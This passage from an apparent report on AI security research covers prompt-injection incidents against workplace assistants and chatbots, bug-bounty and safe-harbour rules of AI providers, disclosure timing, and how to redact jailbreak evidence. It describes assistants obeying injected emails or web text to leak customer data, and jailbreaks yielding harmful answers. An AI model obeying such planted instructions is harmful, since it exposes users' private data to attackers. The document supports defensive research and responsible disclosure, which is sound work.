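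Failures to verify identity have also harmed real users. Willison reports that in 2026 attackers gained access to high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI support chatbot for it. He considered this barely a prompt injection, because Meta had connected the chatbot to a system that could skip the usual account recovery steps.

### Injections against workplace assistants

In the Copilot Studio case, the model was the main weakness. The researcher, Sharbat, attacked an agent modelled on a customer-service chatbot that the consulting firm McKinsey uses. He sent it a series of emails with instructions, and it emailed him the contents of a customer database without any action by an employee. He explained in SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* that such agents often have filters on their input and output but none between the model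 and its tools. The data left through a tool, so a filter on the displayed answer could not have stopped it.

This was a direct injection, because the attacker was also the user the agent was serving. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an indirect injection. Copilot searches an employee's email and files, and the company Aim Security showed that an outsider's email could make it disclose internal data when the employee later asked an ordinary question. The flaw is officially recorded as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

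A model failure is harder to repair with confidence than a faulty permission. *Pwn the Enterprise*, the researchers' summary of the Copilot Studio work, lists the flaw as fixed, with an $8,000 bounty, and says the injection they used no longer works. A differently worded email might still work, and the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues give good reason to try one.

The security company Tenable reported seven weaknesses in ChatGPT in November 2025, including hidden instructions in comments on web pages. Express Computer's *Seven Critical Vulnerabilities Open ChatGPT to Data Theft and Hijacking* states that Tenable first tested GPT-4o and later found that several of the weaknesses persisted in GPT-5. OpenAI had not fixed all of them when Tenable published. The shared-conversation flaw was fixed much faster, in eight days, but the flaws also differed in severity, so we can't conclude from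 this comparison that model failures generally take longer to fix.

### Which flaws become public

A single well-documented case proves that a failure was possible in a real product, but it can't show how common the failure is, because nobody chose the product at random or counted the attempts that found nothing. *Pwn the Enterprise* reports that outsiders could find more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, but the demonstration against one agent doesn't show how many of the others would have released their data. Estimating how common a flaw is requires a sample, such as the 100 shops that Kaya and colleagues checked for exposed reviews.

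The cases also don't show that ChatGPT is less secure than its competitors. A popular product with many connected services attracts more researchers, and their reports attract more readers. Which flaws get reported can also depend on what a few people choose to study. Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point found both the channel between accounts and the way around Lockdown Mode, so if he had studied another company's chatbot that year, two of the three ChatGPT cases might be missing.

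Bounties influence what researchers look for. De Ceukelaire's work earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends, which gives other people a reason to examine support chatbots. But companies pay for flaws with serious consequences. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire note that most security teams would treat the misuse of a chat-transcript feature to send unwanted email as merely informative. A researcher therefore has reason to combine small flaws into a dramatic attack, and may never write up those that don't lead to one. Google's Chrome programme marked one of De Ceukelaire's reports "Won't Fix", and it became public because he chose to describe it.

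Companies can also benefit commercially from publicising flaws. In *When AI Trust Breaks*, Check Point used its March finding to argue that businesses need an independent layer of security on top of what AI providers supply. Because Check Point sells security products, it has an incentive to emphasise the worst possible outcome. This doesn't make the finding false, and OpenAI did fix the flaw.

Flaws that providers find themselves are much less visible. According to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026), OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the problem behind the March report, and it completed the fix on 20 February. If Check Point had not also found the problem, the public might never have learned of it. A provider may therefore have fewer public cases either because it searches its own product thoroughly or because nobody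 examines the product.

Criminals have little reason to publish their methods, and their attacks can be hard for others to observe. A government security notice, *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), describes shared ChatGPT pages with a fake message that the website was unavailable and users should download an app. The attackers used ChatGPT's normal display features and did not need to escape the sandbox. Push Security, a company that tracked what appears to be the same campaign, captured one of the advertisements leading to such pages but found the ads hard to reproduce, probably because the attackers showed them only in certain places or at certain times.

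## Permission to test and disclosure to providers

Parameter Labs tested its ChatGPT attack only on accounts it controlled, so it could expose only its own private conversations. Many live tests are harder to contain. The table lists the people a test of the camping shop's chatbot could harm.

| Who | Possible harm | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers | They get bad advice because of a planted review | A replica, or pages and accounts that only the tester uses |
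| The shop's owner | The test uses up the budget for the model | A limit on messages, or the tester's own billing |
| People in the shop's records | The attack reveals an order or an address | Invented customers, and stopping at the first proof |
| Moderators | They have to read violent or sexual text that the test produced | Harmless test goals |
| The tester | The provider closes the account or takes legal action | Written permission and a declared test account |

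Testers can easily overlook what their messages cost the chatbot's owner. If each message costs the shop one cent, 5,000 attempts cost $50. A large company would hardly notice, but a small shop could reach its spending limit, and its chatbot would stop answering customers. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *GitInject*, where they attacked AI agents that review code. They created and owned every code repository they attacked, and they paid for all the usage. They used measured usage and published prices to estimate what a flood of requests would cost a victim, without running the flood.

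The number of messages a tester needs to send depends on the claim they want to support. One success proves that an attack is possible, so a tester on a live site can stop there. Estimating a success rate may take hundreds of attempts, which should be run on a replica. If the replica uses a commercial model, the hostile messages still reach the provider, and the tester can avoid this only by running an open model on their own machine.

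Harmless goals work well for testing injections. For example, if a tester uses outside text to make the chatbot recommend a bottle that does not exist, this proves that such text can steer the answer. Harmless goals work less well for jailbreaks, because the test needs a request that the model normally refuses. The tester can choose the mildest such request and stop after one answer. Isbarov and colleagues dropped one attack because it required text that violates providers' content rules, and they left it out of their count of confirmed attacks.

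In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic tells researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it exists. They may not keep any data they find and must report any they see by accident. In the shop, a tester who suspects that the chatbot reveals other people's orders should create a second account with an invented address, use the first account to try to obtain that address, and stop as soon as it appears.

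### What terms, law and bounty rules permit

A provider's terms of service are a contract with the user. They often prohibit practices such as reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a provider could interpret either ban broadly to cover a security test. A tester who breaks the terms may lose the account or face a claim for breach of contract.

Liability under computer-misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally depends on whether someone had authorisation to access a system. Someone who breaks into a private server clearly has none, but the case is less clear for someone who types a hostile message into a public chat window. The answer can vary with the country and with what the attack reaches. Obtaining another customer's order details carries much more legal risk than getting a sales chatbot to write a rude poem.

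Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, call the unclear legal protection for AI research a significant barrier. Their employer, HackerOne, runs bug bounty programmes for other companies. It has urged the US Department of Justice to extend its protections for good-faith security research to AI research, and it supports an exemption from copyright restrictions. HackerOne would gain business from more outside testing, but its requests suggest that AI researchers can't safely rely on the existing protections.

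A safe harbour reduces this uncertainty. It is a provider's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith under its rules, though many cover only lawsuits. The promise binds only the company that makes it. If the shop's chatbot runs on Anthropic's model, a promise from Anthropic doesn't prevent the shop's owner or the plugin company from objecting to a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* explicitly excludes systems that other companies operate, even those under an Anthropic web address. Kaya and colleagues had a similar gap in their permission, because the bounty they relied on came from the plugin's developer, not the 300 site owners.

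Bounty terms also favour the company that writes them. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* limit what a researcher can recover in a claim against the company to $100 and allow the company to change the terms at any time. A tester should therefore save a dated copy of the rules before starting.

### The rules of three providers in late 2026

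Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI now pay for some jailbreaks, but only from researchers they have accepted.

The next table compares Anthropic and OpenAI with Microsoft. It draws on Anthropic's general bounty policy and *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Microsoft's general terms and *Copilot Bounty Program*, and the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) announced in March.

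| | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Outside the general bounty; a separate programme pays up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks on biological questions | No bounty for harmful content, but researchers can report it | Outside the public programme; private campaigns cover subjects such as biological risk |
| Injections | Not named; the general bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code | Eligible if they affect the security of someone other than the attacker | Eligible if outside text hijacks a user's agent at least half the time |
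| Safe harbour | A promise not to sue, but its disclosure policy excludes tests of the models | Yes, for good-faith research within the rules | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Publication | After written confirmation; in the jailbreak programme, only with consent | A general description after the fix, and attack details 30 days later | No rule in the announcement; the biological campaign requires a non-disclosure agreement |

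Microsoft and OpenAI reward reports of injections that harm another user, though OpenAI handles them in its safety programme, separate from its bounty for conventional security flaws. All three companies exclude jailbreaks from their general bounties. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives reasons for a similar exclusion. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google also rewards the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same one. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, about two years after first extending bounties to AI, the company announced a new reward programme for security problems in its AI tools that still excluded content problems.

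Duplicates are a real difficulty. The argument about the user's own session is weaker, because weapon instructions can hurt people who have never used the chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently accept this for biological weapons, since they pay for jailbreaks on that subject.

OpenAI's threshold for injections excludes some serious attacks. In the earlier example of a hidden instruction in a supplier's document, 40 of 1,000 sessions sent a customer list to the attacker. That 4% success rate is far below the required 50%. But the threshold saves OpenAI from investigating results that its staff can't reproduce. If an attack's success rate is near the threshold, the tester needs repeated trials, and the announcement doesn't specify how many. With eight successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%, so the true rate could still be just under half. Nine successes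 would raise the lower end to about 60%.

Companies also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Microsoft normally pays nothing for an attack that reveals part of a system prompt, whereas Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks found by Yang and colleagues as medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI gives no reward for a jailbreak that only produces rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Because these outputs are also the safest goals for a test, a careful jailbreak tester may earn nothing.

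Independent jailbreak researchers are in an especially unclear position at Anthropic. The company welcomes jailbreak reports by email, but its disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, and its safe harbour covers only research that follows the policy. Someone who finds a jailbreak outside the special programme is therefore invited to report it but has no clear promise of legal protection.

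Anthropic gives researchers it accepts into the programme free access to a model for authorised attacks. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's biological campaign also requires a non-disclosure agreement. Such secrecy is reasonable for this subject, but an academic who needs to publish may prefer to work outside the programme, with less protection.

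Microsoft's rules create a similar problem for academics. Researchers who want a bounty can't describe an unfixed flaw in a paper they submit for review, even though review is usually confidential and takes months.

### A common system for reporting flaws

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the reporting of AI flaws lags far behind that of software flaws. The 34 authors, from 24 organisations including Google, Microsoft and HackerOne, make three proposals.

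The first proposal in Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* is a standard flaw report. The report would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For harmful answers, it should also state how often they occur. This would help a provider distinguish a jailbreak that worked once in 200 attempts from one that works every time.

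The second is for every provider to run a disclosure programme that accepts safety flaws as well as security flaws and includes a safe harbour. Researchers should be able to report anonymously and discuss the repair with the provider, which a plain email address doesn't support well. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the safe harbour should protect researchers from account bans as well as lawsuits. Fear of suspension was one reason Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their experiments. But a provider can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, because account bans also stop real attackers. Registered test accounts are a possible compromise. Microsoft already asks researchers to put a marker in the account name where possible, and Anthropic requires participants in its general bounty to use a HackerOne email address.

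The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. A flaw in one system often exists in others, and a researcher may not know which products contain the same model. The centre would send each report to the affected companies, decide how long to wait before publication and handle requests for more time. In April 2025, the authors were planning a prototype website for flaw reports and discussing a trial of the centre with partners.

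Providers have since adopted parts of the second proposal. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of some risks that aren't conventional security flaws, and Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content through its security portal. Legal protection has changed less, at least for jailbreaks. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy has a field for an AI safe harbour, which suggests that HackerOne recognises such a promise. The field is empty, but this may only mean that nobody filled it in.

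The providers' rules show little sign of the other two proposals. Microsoft and Anthropic each list the details they want and use their own reporting channels. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately, a task the centre would take over. The companies may also have acted for their own reasons, since Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty predates the paper.

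### Why a jailbreak may have no repair date

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately tells the provider about a flaw and allows time for a fix before publishing. The shared-conversation flaw in ChatGPT suited this process well, because OpenAI could identify the fault, repair it on its own servers and check that the attack no longer worked.

A programmer often can't fix a jailbreak by correcting a fault in the code, because the jailbreak exploits what the model learned in training. The provider may have to retrain the model, add a filter or accept more refusals of harmless requests. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) writes that jailbreaks are inherently complex to fix, that bug bounties rarely cover them explicitly, that they don't receive CVE entries and that developers often say nothing publicly about them.

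A provider's patch may block only one wording of an attack. If a company trains its input filter on the exact prompt in a report, the filter will stop that prompt when the researcher retests it, and both sides may call the flaw fixed. Someone who reads the published description could then reword the prompt and get through. A useful retest needs versions of the attack that the provider hasn't seen, but each one that succeeds starts the process again. Rules that count from the date of a fix, such as Microsoft's 30 days, are hard to apply when neither side can say that the flaw is gone.

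Disclosure becomes harder as more companies are affected. If each of four providers independently has an 80% chance of finishing a repair within 90 days, the chance that all four finish in time is only 41% (0.8⁴). Otherwise, the researcher must either wait for the slowest company or publish while some products are still vulnerable. Responsibility may also be unclear within one product. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in an OpenAI model directly to OpenAI, but someone who sees only Copilot's answer may not know whether the model or Microsoft's software caused it.

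Many injections fall between these two cases. Training a model to ignore every hostile instruction has no obvious end point, but a developer can remove a tool's permission or keep reviews out of the document store. The researcher and developer can agree on a date for these repairs even if the model remains easy to mislead.

### Deadlines, negotiated delays and immediate publication

Supporters of a fixed deadline want to prevent a company from postponing a repair indefinitely. In software security, the deadline is commonly 90 days. Everyone knows the date in advance, and the researcher doesn't have to judge whether the company's reasons for delay are good. Seven of the eight plugins that Kaya and colleagues reported were still vulnerable more than a year later, which supports the concern about delay.

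A disclosure deadline doesn't make a flaw fixable, however. If a universal jailbreak still works on day 90, full publication gives it to people who could not have found it themselves. Researchers who impose a deadline may also lose money, because Microsoft withdraws their eligibility for a bounty. The objection to deadlines is strongest against publishing the working attack. A researcher could still announce at the deadline that the flaw exists and what it allows.

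With a negotiated delay, the researcher and the provider can set a period that fits the repair and extend it if a second company turns out to be affected. Anthropic asks for this kind of arrangement. It supports researchers' right to publish but wants to coordinate the timing, and it asks them to disclose nothing until they have its written confirmation.

The company has more power in such a negotiation because it knows how the repair is going, usually benefits from the researcher's silence and may still owe the researcher a bounty. If the company stops replying, a researcher who has agreed to wait for confirmation has no end date. The independent centre that Longpre and Appel propose could decide whether a request for more time is justified. Until such a centre exists, the two sides can agree at the start on a latest date that applies even if the company stops replying.

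The case for immediate publication is that attackers may already know about the flaw, and users can't protect themselves against something they haven't heard of. Isbarov and colleagues make a related argument for releasing their attacks. They argue that the weak configurations are public, that any maintainer who knows about the countermeasures can apply them today with little effort, and that withholding the analysis would leave attackers with an advantage.

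This argument depends on whether the people at risk can protect themselves. The camping shop's owner can turn off a tool or remove reviews within minutes of reading a warning. Nobody outside the provider can retrain its model, so publishing a jailbreak immediately helps attackers more than defenders unless criminals are already using it widely. Isbarov and colleagues thought maintainers could protect themselves, but still gave the providers time to respond before publishing.

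A fixed deadline seems the best of the three for a flaw in one company's software, because it puts pressure on the only party that can fix it. For a jailbreak that affects several companies, a negotiated delay with a cutoff date is more sensible, provided the researcher doesn't have to release the full attack on that date.

### Two accounts of reporting

Isbarov and colleagues reported their confirmed vulnerabilities to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with full reproduction details and suggested countermeasures. They released the attacks after the agreed disclosure period had ended. They didn't separately notify the companies about two attacks of a type that was already public. Their disclosure statement doesn't give the length of the period or the companies' replies, so readers can't judge from it how well the process worked.

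Rivasseau had a less orderly experience reporting a jailbreak that affected models from three companies. He sent OpenAI a report through its content form on 20 May 2026 and received replies within days. Support staff accepted a full transcript and passed the findings to the responsible teams, and he mentions no request for payment or an agreement. He reported the jailbreak to Google twice on the same day through Gemini's feedback function and received no reply.

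He had first written to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and wrote again on 20 May. He says he received no meaningful feedback. He then contacted individual researchers whose addresses he found on Anthropic's papers. One replied, took a detailed report and promised to circulate it.

Rivasseau writes that he found no way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic other than the email address he used. Anthropic's jailbreak programme had been open to applications since March, though it focuses on biological questions, and its bounty policy of 7 May gave a different email address for jailbreaks. He had still followed Anthropic's published instructions, because its disclosure policy names the address he used. A single reporting page would have avoided the confusion.

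Both accounts come from the researchers, and the companies might describe the same events differently. They don't show which company handles reports best. Rivasseau used a dedicated form for OpenAI, an email address for Anthropic and a general feedback button for Google, so the differences may come partly from the channels. Isbarov and colleagues could offer specific countermeasures, which probably made their findings easier to assign to an engineering team.

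A company may also act on a report without answering it. By 5 June, the Gemini model that Rivasseau had tested was giving shorter and less detailed harmful answers. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model that no longer allowed a setting his attack depended on, a change he had recommended. He would like to believe that his report contributed, but he doesn't know. Without a reply, a researcher can't tell whether a company is still working on a repair, has finished it or never read the report, and so has little basis for deciding when to publish.

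## Publishing the evidence: screenshots, redaction and withheld prompts

After reporting a flaw and settling on a publication date, a researcher still has to decide what evidence to publish. Readers need enough of it to believe the claim, but some of it could help an attacker or expose someone's private data.

### What a screenshot can support

Many claims about live chatbots rest on a screenshot. A genuine screenshot proves that the product displayed the answer shown at least once, which is enough to refute a claim that it never gives such answers.

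A screenshot of a harmful answer doesn't show how often the chatbot gives one. If a harmful answer appears once in 100,000 conversations, a chatbot that holds ten million conversations a day will give about 100 of them daily. If users post screenshots of those 100, readers don't see the other 9,999,900 conversations.

A screenshot also shows only what fits on the screen. An earlier message, a saved memory or an uploaded file may have contained instructions to give the strange answer. A user could tell the chatbot to answer the next question with a particular sentence, then capture only the question and the reply. A model name on the screen may also be misleading, since ChatGPT has passed parts of conversations to a different model.

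Finally, a screenshot can be faked without any skill in image editing. A user can change the text of a loaded page in a web browser and then take a screenshot. The image will contain no traces of editing because only the page was changed.

Other records can fill these gaps, though each leaves some doubt.

| What the screenshot leaves open | Record that helps | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
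| How often it happens | A log of every attempt, including failures | Whether the tester left some out |
| What came earlier | The whole conversation, with settings, memory and files | Text that the provider or developer added out of sight |
| Which model answered | The date and time, and the model name that the API returned, if the tester used the API | Which filters were running |
| Whether the image is genuine | A repeat by someone else, or a copy of the conversation on the provider's own site | Whether a failed repeat means a forgery, a fix or bad luck |

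A tester can also prove that nobody changed the evidence later by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file on the day of the test. The hash is a short string computed from the file, and any change to the file produces a different string. A reviewer who receives the file months later can compute the hash again and compare the two. A match doesn't prove that the file was genuine to begin with. If the text being hashed is short, the tester should add random characters to it first, because otherwise someone could discover the text by hashing likely guesses until one matched.

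For their 2023 survey of early prompt injections, Rossi and colleagues looked for claims that several sources supported with credible screenshots, then tried the attacks themselves on ChatGPT and GPT-3. They included an attack if several sources documented it well or their own test confirmed it. Some attacks had stopped working by the time of testing, and the researchers did not record which. Several posts may also copy one original, as often happens on forums. This method was reasonable for listing the kinds of attack that existed, but it couldn't show how reliably any of them worked.

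### Four things to remove

A record of an attack can contain four kinds of sensitive material, and the reason for removing each is different.

- **The attack text.** Other people could copy it. This reason becomes weaker once the provider has fixed the flaw.
- **The harmful answer.** Weapon instructions are dangerous to print even if nobody can repeat the attack that produced them, so a fix to the chatbot makes no difference.
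- **Personal data.** The people named in a conversation did not agree to appear in a paper. A model can also invent an address that happens to belong to someone.
- **Account and session details.** These can identify the tester or give a stranger access to the account. A session token, the string that keeps a user logged in, works like a password until it expires. The tester should cancel exposed tokens and keys as well as redact them, because other copies may exist.

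Authors who focus on covering the harmful answer can easily overlook the rest of the screenshot, such as the conversation's web address. If the conversation is shared, that address leads to the full text.

### How redaction fails

Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours according to a fixed rule, so the same text in the same font produces the same blur. Someone with a list of possible texts can blur each one and compare it with the screenshot. A six-digit order number has only a million possibilities, and a program that checked 1,000 a second would try them all in less than 17 minutes. A long, unpredictable message is much harder to recover this way. Replacing the pixels with an opaque block prevents the comparison.

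In a PDF, a black box may only cover the text, so a reader can still select and copy it. Deleting the words before adding the box is better but can still leave clues. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, recovered first and last names from tiny horizontal shifts in character positions, even where the text beneath the box was gone. They examined 11 popular redaction tools, including Adobe Acrobat, and found that the tools leaked information about the removed text. They also recovered hundreds of redactions in real documents, some of them from US government investigation reports.

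Names are easier to recover than most text because there are relatively few to try. The leak probably helps less in recovering a long attack message. For a transcript, the author can avoid the problem by replacing every name with the same label, such as "[name]", before creating the PDF.

Cropping can also leave the hidden part of an image in the file. Some programs store the whole image with an instruction to display only part of it, so another user can undo the crop. A file may still contain a small preview from before the crop. The author should export the visible part as a new image and inspect the file that readers will download.

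None of these precautions help if the remaining text lets a reader work out what is missing. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this for computer code, using a system in which language models read a paper about a jailbreak and write a program that carries it out. The system rebuilt 30 attacks, eight of them without usable code from the original researchers. Based on the published figures, the rebuilt versions of those eight had an average success rate of about 86%, compared with 90% in the original papers.

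For five other attacks, the researchers ran the system with and without the original code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it. The code added about 5 percentage points for the simplest attacks and 49 for one of the most complicated. Fang and colleagues chose these five partly because they included the largest gains, so the average may not apply to other attacks. In addition, most of the original tests used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old models.

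These results show that withholding code offers limited protection. They are weaker evidence about withholding prompts, because the system copied prompt templates from the papers wherever it found them.

### One record before and after redaction

Suppose a tester finds that the camping shop's chatbot sometimes explains how to disable the safety valve on a gas stove. The tester sends the same message in each of 25 new conversations, and the chatbot gives the procedure in four of them. In one of those four, it also quotes an internal service note that names an employee.

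| Part of the record | Private copy | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack text | The full message of 140 words | "One user message that claims an authority the user doesn't have" |
| Harmful answer | Nine numbered steps | "A nine-step procedure, which two repair technicians judged correct and complete" |
| Personal data | The employee's name and job title | "[employee]" |
| Account and session | Email address and conversation link | "Free test account, no earlier warnings" |
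| Refusals | The exact wording of all 21 | The same |
| Results | The time and outcome of each attempt | The same |

The published version supports a success rate of 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 35%. Readers can judge for themselves from the wording of the refusals whether the model or a filter stopped the other attempts. They have to trust the technicians about the answer, and they can't repeat the test. The tester therefore gives the private copy to the shop's developer and an independent reviewer, and publishes its hash so the reviewer can confirm which file the paper describes.

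The tester also has to check whether a stranger could identify anyone from the published version. If it replaced an employee's name with "[stove technician]" and the shop's staff page listed only one stove technician, any reader could identify the employee.

### What three studies published

Three papers from 2026 made different choices about what evidence to publish. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used a specially trained model to attack Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in conversations of up to ten rounds. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.4 and other OpenAI models. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) studied previously published attacks that use images.

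| Study | Attack text | Harmful answers | Access to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owiredu-Ashley | Withheld, along with two of the five attack goals | Unclear | Researchers can ask the author |
| Polyakov and Kuznetsov | Templates printed without their harmful examples | Shortened to two or three steps | Full answers on request for legitimate research |
| Chen and colleagues | One example blurred | Omitted from the paper and the public archive | A restricted archive holds selected images and full answers |

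*ADVERSA* states that its conversation logs will be released, but also that the generated content was not distributed. Each log normally includes the attacker's prompts, so the author would have to remove them before releasing the logs. The paper also lists the attacker model among its released materials. Anyone who can run that model could generate new prompts, so withholding the old ones protects less than it seems to.

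Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the companies because the successful prompts used well-known types of framing. But if the exact wording was useful enough to withhold from the public, it might also have helped the companies fix their chatbots.

The jailbreaks succeeded in four of 15 conversations, or 27%. The paper warns that one conversation for each combination of model and goal can't establish a stable rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 52%. Without the prompts, readers can't repeat the conversations to narrow that range, but they can check the paper's arithmetic. The paper says that the attacker model's own refusals used up three of Gemini's ten possible turns, but Gemini's five conversations averaged 8.2 rounds, or about 41 turns in total. The refusals therefore explain less of Gemini's apparent resistance than the paper suggests.

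Polyakov and Kuznetsov gave OpenAI the full details before publishing. They removed the harmful examples from the published templates but kept the structure, which is their main contribution. They also paraphrased the most sensitive answer, about a weapon, and left out the weapon's dimensions and materials. These choices keep dangerous instructions out of the paper but do much less to stop readers from copying the method.

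Chen and colleagues had less to withhold, because their harmful requests come from a public set of 313. If the blurred example shows one of these, a reader could identify it by trying all 313, but would only recover a request that is already public.

Restricting access to the models' answers is a greater problem because it makes the paper's main result harder to check. In that result, breaking the link between an image and the harmful request lowered one model's attack success rate by about 12 percentage points. The paper also reports that different automatic judges disagreed by roughly 10 points. An outsider who doubts the result would want another judge to score the answers, but the public archive contains only the original scores. They could use the restricted archive instead if it includes the relevant answers and its access rules allow this.

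### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared tests for AI, has published a more detailed policy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems, whose models anyone can download, with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 subjects such as violent crime, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. Each system received the requests both in plain form and rewritten with known jailbreaks. Each attack used a single text message. The published results leave out one of the 12 attacks because the automatic judge could not evaluate it properly.

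The main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Under attack, the average share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The three smallest systems had an average rise of about 21 points. If the overall average gives each system equal weight, the average change for the five larger ones was about −0.5 points ((8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) ÷ 5). Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the rewritten requests.

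The judge tended to label safe answers as unsafe. If it mislabeled the same share of safe answers with and without an attack, the error could not create a gap between the two conditions and would slightly shrink a real one. But if it mislabeled 5% of safe answers to plain requests and 10% of safe answers to attacks, the error would add about 4.5 points to the gap, assuming roughly a tenth of the answers were actually unsafe. To check for this, an outsider would need the answers themselves or the judge's error rate for each condition.

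Maple and colleagues publish each system's overall grade and resilience gap, the scoring rules and the judge's measured error rates. They report results by subject and by type of attack only as totals for all eight systems. They withhold the prompts, the templates, the code and the names of the specific attacks. They also withhold the models, instructions and thresholds that make up the automatic judge.

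Besides limiting misuse, this secrecy makes the test harder to game. If the test were public, a developer could train a model on it and get a better score without making the model safer in general. Similarly, a developer with access to the judge could tune a model's answers to satisfy it.

MLCommons withholds each system's results by subject because they are not yet accurate enough. The judge's error rate is still too high, and 24 requests per subject are too few, even when the researchers rewrite each one in several ways. MLCommons plans to publish more detail when it can give margins of error that include the judge's mistakes.

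MLCommons keeps the attacks, prompts, answers, human labels and scores so that authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine them under controlled conditions. A member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks. These arrangements give readers more assurance than an author's promise to share data on request, but a member is less independent than an outsider, and reviewing the attacks doesn't establish that the scores are right.

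MLCommons treats every publication decision as irreversible and considers the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. Its questions include whether the content has any lawful use and whether attackers lack information or physical materials. For weapons, where specialised knowledge is a major barrier, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than combined results for all systems. For child sexual exploitation, it plans to publish results for each system in future despite the severity of the harm, because child-safety experts said these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

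### How often researchers release attacks

*Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Happe and Cito, examines 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about autonomous agents that break into computer systems. The rates it reports may differ for jailbreak research, which studies chatbots.

| What the paper did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Released the code | 21 | 39% |
| Printed attack prompts but did not release all the code | 6 | 11% |
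| Withheld the code or restricted access, citing security | 4 | 7% |
| Said nothing about availability | 23 | 43% |

Half of the papers released code or prompts. Most of the others gave no reason for keeping this material private, so withholding it was not necessarily a sign of greater care.

Of the 27 papers that released something, 70% acknowledged that criminals could misuse the work, compared with 44% of the other 27. The groups are small, so the difference could be due to chance. The result still counts against the assumption that researchers who release attacks haven't thought about the danger.

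About 57% of the 54 papers mentioned possible misuse, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against it, such as restricting access or giving defenders specific advice. Nine papers described getting around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's provider.

Happe and Cito could count only the precautions that papers reported, so some researchers may have taken precautions without mentioning them. Reporting may improve under new conference rules. For 2026, the security conference USENIX requires authors to describe how they reduced possible harms or to list the harms that remain. But authors can satisfy such a rule by describing a risk without reducing it, and Happe and Cito expect the gap may persist.

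### The case for and against full release

Full release lets other people find mistakes. According to Maple and colleagues, JailbreakBench requires submissions to include open attack materials for this reason. Fang and colleagues illustrated the benefit by rebuilding 30 attacks. The average success rate differed from the published one by only 0.26 percentage points, but rates for individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above. Someone choosing a defence against one particular attack would want to know about such a difference.

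When the evidence is private, readers can't easily tell a jailbreak that worked once, or only according to a lenient judge, from one that works every time. Publishing the exact attacks also lets defenders run them against their own filters.

The case for withholding a jailbreak prompt depends on how many people could use it but not find it themselves. Suppose ten people could discover the jailbreak on their own and another 1,000 would use it if they could copy it. Publishing it in full raises the number of possible attackers from ten to 1,010. If only 5% of the 1,000 can rebuild it from a redacted paper, there are 60 possible attackers. If automated tools let 60% of them rebuild it, there are 610, and redaction is much less useful.

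Nobody seems to have measured these shares for a real attack, so there is no direct evidence that redaction reduces misuse. Fang and colleagues tested whether a system can rebuild attacks, but not whether people do so for harmful purposes. They acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier.

Providers are in the best position to find out whether redacting a paper reduces attempts to copy its attack. They could count attempts that resemble a published attack before and after the paper appears, then compare redacted papers with complete ones. Researchers are more likely to redact dangerous attacks, which may attract more interest from criminals anyway, so the comparison would need to account for how dangerous each attack is.

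### What should change the decision

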